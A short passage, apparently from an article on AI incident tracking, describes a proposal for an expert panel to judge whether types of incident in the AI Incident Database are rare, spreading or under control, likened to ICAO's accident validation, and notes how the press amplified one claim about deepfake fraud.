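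They propose a remedy from public health, in which a panel of experts would examine the counts, the amount of use and the press coverage, then judge whether a type of incident was rare, spreading quickly or under control. The press can pick up such judgments. Four days after an AIID blog post called deepfake fraud "a default business model", a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". The panel would resemble the group that validates ICAO's accident list, except that ICAO's experts have a far better idea of how many flights there were.
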